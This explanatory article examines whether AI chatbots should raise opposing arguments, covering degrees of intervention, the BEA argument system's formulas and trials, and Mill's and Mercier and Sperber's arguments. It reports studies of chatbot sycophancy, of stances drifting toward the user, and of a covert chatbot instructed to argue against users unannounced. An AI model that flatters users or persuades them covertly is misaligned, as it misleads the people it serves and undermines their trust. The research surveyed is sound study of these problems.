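# Should AI systems prompt people to consider opposing arguments?

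## What does it mean for an AI to nudge someone towards opposing arguments?

Deliberate balance is a design in which an AI system brings up arguments against a view its user has stated. Researchers have built such systems for exploring debates, reading opinion pieces and discussing politics, and a general-purpose chatbot can do much the same with a few lines of instruction. Supporters see it as a remedy for people's tendency to look for information that agrees with them and chatbots' tendency to agree with people, which reinforce each other. Critics reply that giving users something other than what they asked for does not help them, and that a show of balance misleads when the evidence mostly favors one side. The strength of either case depends a good deal on what exactly the AI does.

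Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they oppose voting by mail and asks for arguments on their side. One argument is that a ballot filled in at home lacks the privacy of a polling booth, so a relative can pressure the voter. Another is that a mailed ballot can arrive too late to count. On the other side, voting by mail reaches people who cannot easily get to a polling place, and it leaves a paper ballot that officials can recount.

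### Five degrees of intervention

The chatbot can treat the supporters' arguments in at least five ways, from the least to the most interventionist:

1. It gives the other side on request. The chatbot lists the arguments against mail voting and stops. If the user later asks what supporters think, it answers that just as fully.
2. It answers with both sides by default. The reply runs "Opponents argue... Supporters argue...", as it would for anyone asking about mail voting, unless the user tells the chatbot to leave the supporters out.
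3. It offers the other side. After the arguments against, the chatbot asks, "Would you like to see how supporters answer these?" Nothing more appears unless the user says yes.
4. It volunteers a counterargument. After the arguments against, the chatbot adds, "One point on the other side: mail ballots are on paper, so officials can recount them."
5. It substitutes an opposing argument. The user asks for one more argument against mail voting and gets an argument in favour in its place.

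At degrees 1 and 2, the AI doesn't need to know where the user stands. From degree 3 upwards, it has to identify the user's position and respond to it. This is why an offer ranks above a two-sided answer, even though it adds less text that the user didn't ask for.

Working systems exist at several of these degrees. In BEA, an argument system from Ulm University described in *Towards Modelling Self-imposed Filter Bubbles in Argumentative Dialogue Systems* (Aicher, Minker and Ultes, 2022), users ask for a pro or con argument themselves (degree 1). *ArguMentor* (2024) presents a reading tool that highlights the main claims in an opinion piece and generates counterarguments to them (degree 4). *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two chatbots built for an experiment with 83 people. One answered each message with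 an argument for the user's view and an argument against it (degree 2). The other replied each time with "I understand, but I disagree, because..." (degree 4, repeated every turn).

Degrees 1 and 2 are easy to confuse because many chatbot answers end with a caveat. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) randomly assigned 774 people to read ChatGPT's answer to one of two oppositely slanted queries on the same topic. Every answer acknowledged the opposing view, but readers' beliefs still differed in the direction of the query, by about half a standard deviation on gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy. Three paragraphs against mail voting that end with "supporters disagree" are therefore more like a one-sided answer than a two-sided one.

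### Openness

An AI can do any of this openly or covertly. At degree 4, an AI acting openly says that the user didn't ask for the extra point and explains why it is there, while one acting covertly puts the same point in the middle of a paragraph as if it were background. Substitution, the most intrusive degree, can be quite open. The later Ulm system that Aicher, Kornmüller and colleagues (2023) present in *Towards Breaking the Self-imposed Filter Bubble in Argumentative Dialogues* explains its choice when it substitutes an argument.

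*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a covert form of nudging. Its chatbot was told to argue against each user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, but at most once per session. A second AI model checked whether each added argument seemed forced, and the platform deleted closing paragraphs that failed the check. In this experiment with 3,160 people, eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

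Those numbers don't isolate the effect of openness, because the two groups also differed in how much they discussed basic income. Forty per cent of the covert group never had a conversation in which it came up, and the average was two or three such conversations over the eight weeks. People in the overt group had a whole conversation about it.

There is also more than one thing to disclose. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*, reports on a survey experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which policy messages persuaded equally well whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author. That label covers authorship only. The mail-voting user already knows that a machine is writing, and may have no idea that the machine has instructions to challenge them. (Whether influence has to be hidden to count as manipulation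 is a matter on which philosophers differ.)

### Nudges, biases and bubbles

The word "nudge" comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's 2008 book *Nudge*, which defines it as a feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing the economic incentives. Mongin and Cozic (2018) argue in *Rethinking nudge* that the word conflates three properties, none of which implies another. A nudge may alter the conditions of choice only slightly, work by exploiting a failure of rationality, or reduce the harm that such failures do.

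An offer to show the supporters' case is a slight alteration, since the user can easily ignore it. It need not exploit any weakness, because the user may accept out of interest. A two-sided default probably does rely on inertia, as few people will bother to ask the AI to leave out the second half. Substitution fits the definition of a nudge badly because it removes the option the user picked, at least for that turn. It can fairly be called a nudge only if the user can get that option back by asking again.

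All of these designs are meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, notice and credit evidence that fits what one already believes. Leung and Urminsky separate two parts of it: people phrase questions in ways that tend to produce answers that agree with them, and they pay more attention to the answers that do. An extra argument can make up for a slanted question, but it does little for a reader who skims past arguments they don't like.

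People often slant their questions without meaning to. When 713 people each named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about and wrote a search query on it, the queries leaned towards what they already believed (a correlation of 0.34), but only 8% said they had been trying to confirm a belief. The slant is also modest. On six set topics, including caffeine and crime rates, most people asked fairly neutral questions, and only 9% to 34% of queries leaned either way, depending on the topic.

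The term "filter bubble" usually refers to the work of an algorithm. When a user clicks on stories about lost mail ballots, for example, a news feed shows them more of these stories, even though the user didn't ask for them. A self-imposed filter bubble is the narrow set of arguments that a person hears because of their own choices. The same user can type "problems with mail voting" into a search engine that keeps no history and get a page of problems. Leung and Urminsky found that, after the 2020 US presidential election, Google searches for "Trump won" relative to "Biden won" were more common in states with a higher Republican vote share (a correlation of 0.53).

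The two bubbles need different remedies. Switching off personalization addresses only the algorithm's bubble. Changing how the system handles the question helps with the self-imposed one. In *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), a Chicago Booth Review podcast, Urminsky describes how an early AI-assisted version of Bing turned the query "Why is nuclear energy dangerous?" into one about risks and benefits. On topics where Bing did this, the slant in users' later beliefs disappeared. In practice the two bubbles overlap, since the algorithm learns from a person's past choices.

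Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user without good reason. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) points out that a chatbot is likely to say yes whether a user asks if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. The paper attributes this partly to training on human feedback, in which people rate the answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. That figure covers users' conduct, not their politics, and other researchers measure sycophancy differently.

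A chatbot is being sycophantic if its answer to "Is mail voting secure?" changes once the user has announced a side, but not if it supplies arguments against mail voting because the user asked for them. Removing sycophancy does not by itself make a chatbot deliberately balanced or lead it to challenge users. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) distinguishes a sycophantic AI from a neutral one, which sets out several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and a challenging one, which questions the user's views.

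### What can change in the user

"Does it work?" has no single answer, because studies of these systems measure quite different things. Each can change while the others stay put.

| Outcome | What a study measures | How it might change for the mail-voting user |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Which arguments the person hears | Hears the point about recounts for the first time, and dismisses it |
| Position | Where the person's opinion lies | Switches from opposing to supporting, as firmly as before |
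| Extremity and confidence | Distance from the neutral point; how sure the person is | Opposes exactly as much, but is 60% sure instead of 90% |
| Reasoning | Quality of reasons; grasp of the other side's case | Opposes just as firmly, but can now state the supporters' case accurately |
| Feelings about opponents | Warmth towards each side | Still opposes, but no longer thinks supporters want to cheat |

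Position and extremity are the easiest to confuse. On a seven-point scale with 4 as neutral, extremity is the distance from 4. If a user moves from 2 to 3, their position shifts by one point and their extremity falls from 2 to 1. If they move from 2 to 6, they change sides but their extremity stays at 2. Confidence is separate from both. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI lowered people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, and there was no sign that an AI instructed to strengthen those beliefs could do so. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, with 3,285 participants, suggests that AI can strengthen beliefs, since brief chats with agreeable chatbots left people both more extreme and more certain.

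Showing people a wider range of views does not guarantee that they will reason better. *How Different, or Different How?* (Tarvirdians, Lorena and Oertel, 2026) compared two ways of choosing which views on hunting to show people. The first rated each view on a single scale from against to for. The second recorded a separate stance on each of five aspects of the issue, so it could pick views that differed from the user's in kind as well as in degree. On average, people saw 13.7 of the 15 possible combinations of aspect and stance with the second method, and 11.0 with the first. However, they did not give deeper reasons with the second method, and were not reliably better at reconstructing someone else's argument (49% correct against 44%). The study had only 63 participants, so it could only have detected a large difference.

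Feelings can also shift without any change of opinion. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Americans talked with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they had picked. The study measured affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other, which averaged 47.5 points beforehand. Compared with talking to a chatbot that posed as a member of their own party and agreed with them, talking to one that posed as a member of the other party and agreed narrowed the gap by 5.3 points, mostly because people warmed to the other party. Talking to one that posed as a member of their own party and disagreed narrowed it by 3.1 points, mostly because people cooled towards their own side. Opinions on the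 issue did not measurably change in either case, and the changes in warmth had faded a month later. So a smaller gap might mean that the mail-voting user thinks better of supporters, or only that they think worse of fellow opponents, which I doubt many designers want.

*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reaches a similar result in a different way. Dialogues that supported participants' views softened their feelings towards opponents more than dialogues that opposed those views. Only about 15% of this difference was consistent with participants having changed their stance.

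Sometimes a nudge does better on one outcome and worse on another. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, 59% of people changed their stated stance after talking with the chatbot that always disagreed, compared with 31% for the balanced one. But people trusted the disagreeing chatbot less. The stance result needs some caution, because a third of the people whose chatbot only agreed with them also changed their stance. This suggests that a fair amount of the change on this measure (agree, disagree or unsure) was wavering that no counterargument caused.

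### Balance and persuasion

Two systems could show a user the same sentence about recounts for different reasons. A system built for balance might show it because the user has so far heard only the case against mail voting, while a system built to persuade might show it because it is the available sentence most likely to change this user's mind.

Balancing and persuasive systems differ in what their designers count as success. If the user reads the point about recounts, thinks it over and still opposes mail voting, a balancing system has worked, but a persuasive system has failed, which is a reason to try something else. Aicher and colleagues therefore require that their system not try to persuade the user or win a debate.

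The designer's aim also affects which arguments appear and how reliable they are. *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*, a news report from the London School of Economics, describes experiments in which arguments dense with factual claims were the most persuasive, but accuracy tended to fall as that density rose. Extra training for persuasion made some chatbots up to 51% more persuasive. A designer who only wants the user to hear the main opposing arguments has no comparable reason to keep adding claims.

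Velez and colleagues also ran a side experiment that gives some idea of how much the chatbot's aim matters when the topic and platform stay the same. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed either to present it favourably or to give a balanced account of its pros and cons. Attitudes towards social media were 0.17 standard deviations more positive after the favourable version than after the balanced one, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

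A system's instructions, and what it does after a user has heard and rejected the opposing argument, are better evidence of which kind of system it is than whether it challenges users on both sides. Checking both sides would catch a campaign's chatbot, which wouldn't tell a supporter of mail voting that voters may be pressured at home. But the covert chatbot in the basic-income experiment would pass, because it argued against the policy to supporters and for it to opponents, with the aim of shifting every user's view. Conceding points to the other side doesn't prove balance either, since that chatbot's arguments against a basic income often began by granting the policy's benefits.

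## How does a system choose which opposing argument to show, and when?

A system needs a stock of arguments, an estimate of where the person stands and a rule for when to step in if it is to show someone an opposing argument at a sensible moment. Most chatbots leave these implicit, but BEA ("Building Engaging Argumentation"), an argument system from Ulm University, spells them out. Annalena Aicher and colleagues have published its formulas and results, so anyone can check how the system measures open-mindedness.

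### BEA's map of the arguments

BEA takes its arguments from the debating website idebate.org instead of writing its own. It has 72 statements on the claim that marriage is an outdated institution, and it presents them one at a time in speech or text. Aicher and colleagues explain that the statements form a tree. The claim is the root, ten main points support or attack it, and 61 further statements each support or attack the statement directly above them.

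Whether a statement supports or opposes the root claim depends on the whole path between them. Suppose the root claim is that marriage is outdated, and one statement attacks it by saying that marriage matters to religious people. A statement below that one, that fewer people are religious than before, attacks the first statement and so supports the root claim.

Users move through the tree by asking for a pro or con argument on the statement BEA has just presented. They can also say that they agree with it, disagree with it, knew it already or think it is wrong. A language classifier matches users' own wording, such as "tell me more", to one of these moves. Human annotators sorted the statements into ten overlapping subtopics, including children, divorce, law and religion, so that BEA can search for an opposing argument on the subject the user asked about.

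A diagram beside the conversation shows which arguments in the current branch the user has not yet heard. Because users can see what is left, BEA assumes that every skip is deliberate, which is a strong assumption. In a trial with 202 people, 27 stopped as soon as they had heard the required ten arguments, and boredom explains that at least as well as closed-mindedness.

### Four measures of a bubble

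BEA uses four scores to estimate how likely a user is to be in a self-imposed filter bubble. *Self-imposed Filter Bubble Model for Argumentative Dialogues* (Aicher, Kornmüller and colleagues, 2023) defines these scores for each subtopic. Each has a maximum of 1, and a higher score on any of them means a bubble is less likely.

| Measure | What it stands for | How BEA calculates it |
|---|---|---|
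| Reflective user engagement | Critical thinking and open-mindedness | From the number of arguments heard on each side |
| Personal relevance | How much the subtopic matters to the user | The user's rating from 1 to 5, divided by 5 |
| True knowledge | What the user has learned | Arguments heard, divided by arguments available |
| False knowledge | Mistaken beliefs | 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5*n*), where *n* is the number of arguments the user has called incorrect |

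The names can be misleading, because a false knowledge score of 1 means that the user has no false knowledge. The score falls to 0.67 after one objection and 0.5 after two. The definition of true knowledge also changed between papers. In 2022 it covered what users knew beforehand, but in the later laboratory study it covered only arguments that were new to them.

Engagement does most of the work. Its basic formula comes from Aicher, Minker and Ultes (2021), in *Determination of Reflective User Engagement in Argumentative Dialogue Systems*, and has two parts:

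*r* = α × (pairs heard ÷ pairs available) + (1 − α) × *s*

A pair is one pro and one con argument. In the 2023 version, the two only have to share a subtopic, and neither has to answer the other. The term *s* gives credit for arguments left over after pairing, and α sets how much pairs count relative to leftovers. The 2021 paper puts α above 0.5 to favour balance.

The 2023 version also takes the user's own opinion into account. In a subtopic with equally many arguments on each side, *s* is 0 if the user has heard at least as many arguments for their own view as against it. If they have heard more against it, then

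*s* = (opposing arguments heard − pairs heard) ÷ (opposing arguments available − pairs heard)

There is a further multiplier on *s*, which starts at 1 and which a designer can adjust.

Suppose BEA had a debate on mail voting in which one subtopic had three arguments for mail voting and three against. With α at 0.6, a user who opposes mail voting would hear two arguments against it, then three for it.

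| Argument heard | Side | Pairs heard | *s* | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A relative can pressure someone voting at home | Against | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A ballot can arrive too late to count | Against | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mail voting reaches people who cannot travel | For | 1 of 3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Officials can recount paper ballots | For | 2 of 3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Voters have time to look up the candidates | For | 2 of 3 | 1 | 0.8 |

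The score in the last row is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. If the fifth argument had been the remaining one *against* mail voting, the score would have stayed at 0.4, even though the user would have heard the same number of arguments. The formula therefore rewards hearing opposing arguments more than hearing arguments in general.

It also lowers this user's score from 0.8 to 0.6 if they hear the one remaining argument, even though they will then have heard them all, because the two sides are now level and *s* drops to 0. The 2021 version avoids this by setting α to 1 when every argument has a partner. But then hearing extra opposing arguments, which the revision was meant to reward, doesn't raise the score.

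BEA takes a weighted average of the subtopics' engagement scores. Larger subtopics count for more, and so do subtopics where the user has gone deeper into the tree, because deeper arguments are more specific. Say the subtopic above has 6 arguments and the user's median depth there is level 2, while a second subtopic has 12 arguments, a median depth of 1 and an engagement score of 0. Multiplying size by depth gives both subtopics a weight of 12, so the overall score is 0.4. BEA takes an unweighted average for the other three measures.

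### The selection rule

BEA treats the four overall scores as coordinates, which place the user at a point in a four-dimensional space. The further this point is from zero, the less likely the user is to be in a bubble. Aicher and colleagues turn that distance into a rule for choosing arguments:

1. For the first five requests, BEA gives users what they ask for. This shows how they explore the topic when left alone.
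2. From then on, it recalculates the user's distance from zero after every turn and compares it with two margins.
3. Below the lower margin, BEA picks the argument that would do most to break the bubble, every time. Between the margins, it looks at how the distance has changed over the last three turns and decides whether to do this or to grant the request. Above the upper margin, it grants the request, provided that the distance did not shrink in the previous turn.
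4. To pick a bubble-breaking argument, BEA lists candidates that sit beside the requested argument in the tree or share the most subtopics with it. It works out what each would do to engagement and true knowledge, and presents the one with the highest values. If this is not the argument the user asked for, BEA explains the switch.

The two margins come from an online study with 102 people. One group always received arguments that fitted their requests and interests, and the other received arguments at random. The first group's average became the lower margin and the second group's average became the upper one. The rule therefore compares users with these two groups, not with an independent standard of open-mindedness.

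The two groups' average scores are also close, corresponding to distances of about 1.22 and 1.34. Most of that distance comes from personal relevance and false knowledge. BEA can't predict either of these before it presents an argument, so it chooses by engagement and true knowledge alone. If personal relevance or false knowledge gets worse after a new argument, BEA gives more weight to that subtopic in later choices.

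The paper includes a made-up dialogue in which the user keeps asking for arguments against the claim that marriage is outdated. BEA replies, "I propose we also consider the opposing view", and says that marriage is losing significance along with religion. When the user asks for more evidence, BEA cites a 2007 survey showing that the number of religious people in Britain had fallen. The user objects that the figure must be out of date, which BEA logs as false knowledge.

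### What happened in the laboratory

In October 2022, Aicher and colleagues tested the rule on 60 people in a university laboratory. Half used the bubble-breaking version. The other half used a version that followed their requests and, when they seemed to lose interest, suggested something closer to their tastes. Everyone talked to BEA by voice and had to listen to at least 20 arguments, which took about 34 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants about the bubble model, only that BEA might make suggestions of its own and that they could return to the previous argument if they disliked one.

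| Result | Interest-led version | Bubble-breaking version |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective user engagement | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Personal relevance | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| True knowledge | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| False knowledge (1 = none) | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| People who changed sides | 2 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Agreement that marriage is outdated (1 to 5), before and after | 3.09 → 3.63 | 2.78 → 3.07 |
| Interest in the topic (1 to 5), before and after | 3.67 → 3.20 | 3.47 → 3.97 |
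| Arguments rejected | 3 | 65 |
| Returns to the previous argument | 1 | 8 |

The difference in changes of side is unlikely to be chance (a two-sided Fisher's exact test gives *p* of about 0.01). Its importance is less clear, because both groups started near the middle of the scale, where a small move is enough to change sides. On average, opinions moved further in the interest-led group, by 0.54 points compared with 0.29 in the bubble-breaking group. The interest-led group requested 297 pro arguments and 172 con arguments, and drifted towards the pro side. The bubble-breaking group finished almost exactly at neutral.

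People did not seem to mind the interruptions much. The bubble-breaking version chose the side of the argument itself 153 times, or about five times per person, and people used the option to go back only eight times. They also became more interested in the topic of marriage, while the other group's interest fell. They rejected arguments 65 times, but "reject" in BEA means disagreeing with an argument, which is expected when people hear the other side. They said they preferred an argument about as often (71 times).

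Their requests changed too. In the first five turns, both groups mostly asked for arguments on their own side. After about the eleventh argument, people in the bubble-breaking group began to ask for pro and con arguments almost equally often, or stopped naming a side. When they did name a side, they chose the one against their own opinion 43% of the time, compared with 15% in the interest-led group. This is the study's best evidence that something changed in the users and not just in what BEA gave them, although some may have learned only that asking for their own side didn't guarantee they would get it.

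### What the engagement score leaves out

The rise in engagement from 0.30 to 0.47 is weaker evidence, although it was the largest effect on the four measures and the main support for the paper's conclusion that the rule works. BEA calculates engagement from the arguments a person hears, regardless of who chose them, so substituting arguments raises the score used to measure whether substitution is working. In the mail-voting example, a user who asked five times for arguments against mail voting, but three times got an argument in favour instead, would score the same 0.8 as a user who had asked for those three arguments in favour.

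The 102-person study shows how easily this can happen. People who received arguments at random had an average engagement score of 0.32, compared with 0.21 for those whose arguments matched their interests. It's implausible that random selection made the first group more open-minded, yet the gap is about two thirds the size of the gap in the laboratory study. The laboratory study had no random group, so it can't show that BEA's model of the user chooses arguments better than random selection would.

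Small subtopics exaggerate the effect further, because a couple of substitutions cover much of a subtopic with only six arguments, such as marriage law. Engagement there was 0.82 with the bubble-breaking version and 0.21 without it. On the subtopic of children, which has 22 arguments, engagement was 0.66 with that version and 0.35 without it.

False knowledge has a different problem. Aicher and colleagues define everything in BEA's database as true, but the database is a collection of debating points, some of which contradict each other. For example, one is that marriage gives children a far more stable environment, and another is that it gives them no more stability than any other monogamous relationship. A user who calls either incorrect loses points for false knowledge. This hardly affected the laboratory results, since participants called an argument incorrect only nine times in total.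 It would matter a great deal on a topic like vaccines, where the system's main task is to tell whether the user or the argument is mistaken.

### Asking before switching

A second version of BEA asks permission before showing an opposing argument. When a user wants another argument for their own side, it says, "I think we should look at the opposite point of view. Alright?" If the user says no, it gives them the argument they requested. This version offers the opposing argument (degree 3), whereas the laboratory version substituted it for the one requested (degree 5). Whether substitution is acceptable at all is a question about autonomy, but the two versions can also show different things about users.

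Weber, Aicher and colleagues (2023), in *Fostering User Engagement in the Critical Reflection of Arguments*, gave this version a new engagement formula. Leaving aside the weights for depth and size, it comes down to

engagement = 1 − |*e* − *c*|

Here *e* is the user's support for the claim, from 0 to 1, and *c* is the fraction of the arguments they have heard so far that oppose it. BEA estimates *e* from the "Agree" and "Disagree" buttons that users press as they go, and treats them as neutral if they press neither. Before each reply, it calculates the score each available argument would produce. It makes the offer only if the best argument on the other side would score higher than the best argument on the side the user asked for.

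Under this formula, a neutral user should ideally hear equal numbers of arguments from each side, but a committed user should hear only opposing arguments. If someone who completely opposes mail voting (*e* = 0) hears only arguments in favour of it, *c* is also 0 and their engagement is a perfect 1. If they hear three arguments on each side, their engagement is 0.5. The earlier formula, with α at 0.6, reverses the ranking, giving 0.4 for the one-sided mix and 0.6 for the balanced one. Although the two formulas share a name and come from overlapping teams, a designer who chooses between them is also deciding whether an opponent of mail voting who ignores their own side's case is a model of reflection.

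In an online experiment with 58 people, this version made 262 offers to 30 of them, nearly nine each, and they accepted 201. Of those 30, 24 heard more arguments against their own view than for it, compared with 15 of the 28 people in the control group. Because users could freely refuse, the accepted offers are better evidence of their willingness to listen than arguments BEA switched to without asking. They may still overstate that willingness, because participants were paid and told to form a well-founded opinion, and "Alright?" is an easy question to say yes to.

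Surprisingly, more than half of the control group, who received no offers, still heard more from the opposing side than from their own. That fits poorly with the idea that people avoid opposing arguments unless a system prompts them. It also contrasts with the interest-led group in the laboratory, who asked for opposing arguments only 15% of the time. The experiments differed in several ways (typing or speaking, online or in a laboratory), so it is hard to say which group is more typical.

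Later studies looked at how people respond to the system's appearance and where they direct their attention. In *BEA*, Aicher, Weber and colleagues (2024) had 46 people hear the arguments from a humanlike figure on the screen and 38 read them in a chat window. People rated the figure as more natural and engaging than the chat window, and were somewhat more inclined to trust it. Their opinions about marriage did not change significantly in either group. This is some evidence against the worry that a friendly face will sway people by itself, though a study of 84 people could easily miss a small effect.

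The Ulm group repeated the comparison between the bubble-breaking and interest-led versions with an on-screen figure and 56 people. The bubble-breaking version again produced higher scores on all four measures, but this time opinions afterwards did not differ significantly. The 11 changes of side in the laboratory have therefore still not been replicated, although this study, with only about 14 people in each of four groups, was too small to refute the earlier result.

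Eye tracking can help distinguish paying attention to an argument from merely hearing it. In *A gaze into argumentative chatbots*, Weber, Hogh and colleagues studied 45 people and found that interventions increased users' focus on "challenger arguments", which go against the user's view. The interventions also changed how much attention people paid to important areas of the screen, and some of the effects varied with the characteristics of the user. Gaze data is more informative than a count of the arguments that BEA has played, but it can't show whether someone considered an argument fairly, because a person can also look closely at an argument to find a flaw in it.

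### Handing the job to a language model

BEA's greatest limitation is that it has only 72 statements. It can discuss only marriage, users can't add their own arguments, and each new topic needs a new tree. A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, doesn't need a tree because it generates its reply word by word from the conversation so far and its designer's instructions. The designer can simply instruct it to work out which side the user is on and raise a point for the other.

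Suppose a user writes, "My aunt's ballot got lost in the post, so I don't trust any of this." BEA would need the user to press a button or request an argument. A language model can infer that the user opposes mail voting because of lost ballots. It can then address that reason, for instance by mentioning that many US states let voters track their ballot online. The nearest available statement in BEA might be about recounts, which wouldn't address the user's concern about lost ballots.

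A designer can leave the whole job to one model or split it up. In a split design, one call to the model labels the user's stance, ordinary code decides whether this is a good moment to show a counterargument, and a second call writes it. Velez and colleagues tested a covert chatbot that was partly split, with a second model checking its additions. ArguMentor can skip the labelling step because it answers the author of an article and doesn't need to know the reader's opinion.

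Much can go wrong when a system has to guess a user's opinion. BEA asks people for their opinion at the start, while a language model often has only the wording of a question to go on. Someone who asks for the case against mail voting may be a supporter preparing for a debate. If the model takes them for an opponent, it will volunteer arguments for mail voting and reinforce the view they already hold. A model also has no built-in record of which arguments a user has heard, beyond the transcript. And because it has no fixed list of arguments, it can't report, as BEA can, that someone has heard two of the three arguments in favour.

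Another problem is that the model's own position can shift. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) assigned each of 266 people one of 50 controversial topics and measured the stances of both the person and the model's output before and after they interacted. Some people read a single statement written by a language model, some debated a standard chatbot that took a position, and some debated a chatbot that also had information about them, such as their background and how they described themselves.

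People's opinions barely changed, but the chatbots' stance moved substantially towards the user's. Personalization increased the movement on both sides. Turns in which participants told a personal story were the most likely to trigger a change in either the person or the chatbot. In one conversation pictured in the paper, about whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers for their children, the chatbot begins a reply with "You've raised some excellent points."

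A chatbot's "stance" here means the position a reader finds in its text, which affects the user in the same way whether or not it reflects anything like a belief. A chatbot instructed to present the case for mail voting might do so at first, but agree within ten minutes that the post can't be trusted, after the user mentions an aunt's lost ballot. A designer who checked only the first reply would conclude that the chatbot challenges its users. The users who push back hardest would stop getting opposing arguments soonest, though they probably have the most to gain from a chatbot that keeps presenting them.

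BEA's statements can't drift like this, because the text of an argument stays the same however often the user objects to it. As a compromise, a designer could fix a list of opposing arguments before the conversation starts and have the language model only choose among them and fit the wording to what the user has said. A second model could then compare each reply with the list and detect when an argument turns into a concession. Someone would have to write and check the list, so the chatbot could do this only on topics its makers had prepared.

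## Why might an AI raise objections that nobody asked for?

Making a chatbot keep arguing the other side takes work, and the user didn't ask for it, so a designer needs a good reason to do it. The best-known reason comes from Chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859), in which the English philosopher John Stuart Mill attacks censorship. He first argues that a silenced opinion may be true. He then takes the harder case, in which the opinion is false, and argues that people still lose something by not hearing it.

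### Being right without knowing why

Someone who holds a true opinion but has never heard it challenged can't say why the objections fail. Mill calls this holding the truth as a prejudice, and writes, "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." If mail voting is a bad idea, but the user who opposes it has no answer to the point about recounts, they are right only by luck.

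Mill also thinks that when a belief goes unchallenged, people keep repeating it but stop acting on it, like Christians who agree that the poor are blessed but live by the customs of their class. He exempts geometry from the need for opposing arguments, because all the argument there is on one side. But in politics, morals and religion, he thinks the truth depends on weighing conflicting reasons, which a person who has seen only one side hasn't done.

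A ban on silencing opponents still lets people ignore them, so it doesn't give a designer a reason to make an AI volunteer objections. But Mill goes further in two places. He says that where an important truth has no opponents, people should imagine some and supply them with the strongest arguments a devil's advocate could devise. He also regrets that modern education has nothing like Socrates' questioning, and would like teachers to find some contrivance that makes difficulties as vivid to a learner as if they were "pressed upon him by a dissentient champion, eager for his conversion". A chatbot that volunteers counterarguments could reasonably count as such a contrivance.

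Mill admits, though, that free discussion often makes committed partisans more partisan, and says that the benefit goes to calmer bystanders. A private chat with an AI has no bystanders, only the person whose view is being challenged. Mill's argument therefore applies best to users who hold their opinion loosely or who came to learn.

Mill also says people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and defend them in earnest. Hearing them from one's own teachers isn't enough, because teachers put the arguments in their own words and attach a refutation. Read strictly, this rules out chatbots, which have no stake in how anyone votes. But it would also rule out the devil's advocate, so Mill can't have meant it quite that strictly. His underlying worry is about feeble versions of the opposing case, and chatbots can produce these too, for example by following three paragraphs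 against mail voting with one mild sentence about paper ballots.

### Lazy alone, stricter with others

Mill assumes that people who hear a good objection will think about it. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber explain why they might. They argue that human reasoning evolved to help people justify themselves to others and judge the reasons others give, rather than to help individuals find the truth by themselves.

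People hold their own reasons to a lower standard than other people's. When they argue for a view, they look for reasons that support it and settle for the first that will do. This is lazy but efficient, since in a conversation the other person will soon point out which reason needs more work. They judge someone else's reasons much more strictly, particularly when they don't already accept the conclusion.

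In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues showed that people are more critical of an argument when they think it is someone else's. Participants solved reasoning problems and explained their answers, then assessed explanations attributed to other people, one of which was actually their own. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it when their original answer was wrong, so they weren't just being contrary.

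People thinking alone are lazy about checking their own reasons, and nobody else is there to check them strictly. They collect reasons for what they already thought and grow surer of it. The user whose aunt's ballot got lost has no cause to look for a weakness in that story. If a friend mentions that voters can track their ballots online, the user has to either drop the reason or improve it, perhaps by saying that tracking shows a ballot is missing but doesn't bring it back. Of the arguments for volunteering an objection, this one most directly explains why the chatbot shouldn't wait for a request, because a lazy reasoner won't make one.

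The theory requires a person who cares enough to answer back, and a partner who objects to the reason that person actually gave and keeps objecting until they reply. A stock list of the benefits of mail voting doesn't do this, and neither does a chatbot whose position drifts towards the user's, as happened in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues.

Mercier and Sperber use the same idea to explain why like-minded groups adopt more extreme views. Everyone adds reasons for the same side, and nobody checks them. A chatbot that agrees with its user creates the same conditions, so we would expect the user to become more confident.

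### What happens when a chatbot agrees

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* shows how this could happen even if the chatbot says nothing false and the user reasons correctly. In a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960, people learn that 2-4-6 fits a hidden rule and try to work out the rule. Someone might guess "even numbers going up by two" when the real rule is "any rising numbers". An agreeable assistant offers 8-10-12 and 20-22-24 as further examples, which also fit the real rule.

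Suppose only one in ten random examples of the real rule would also fit the guess. Someone who thought the assistant's examples were random would consider each one ten times more likely under the guess than under the real rule. Starting from even odds, two examples would bring them to 100 to 1 in favour of a wrong answer. But the assistant picked the examples to match the guess, so they are no evidence for it.

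In an experiment with 557 people on a version of this puzzle, an ordinary chatbot hindered people from finding the rule about as much as one instructed to flatter. People who received unbiased examples found the rule five times as often.

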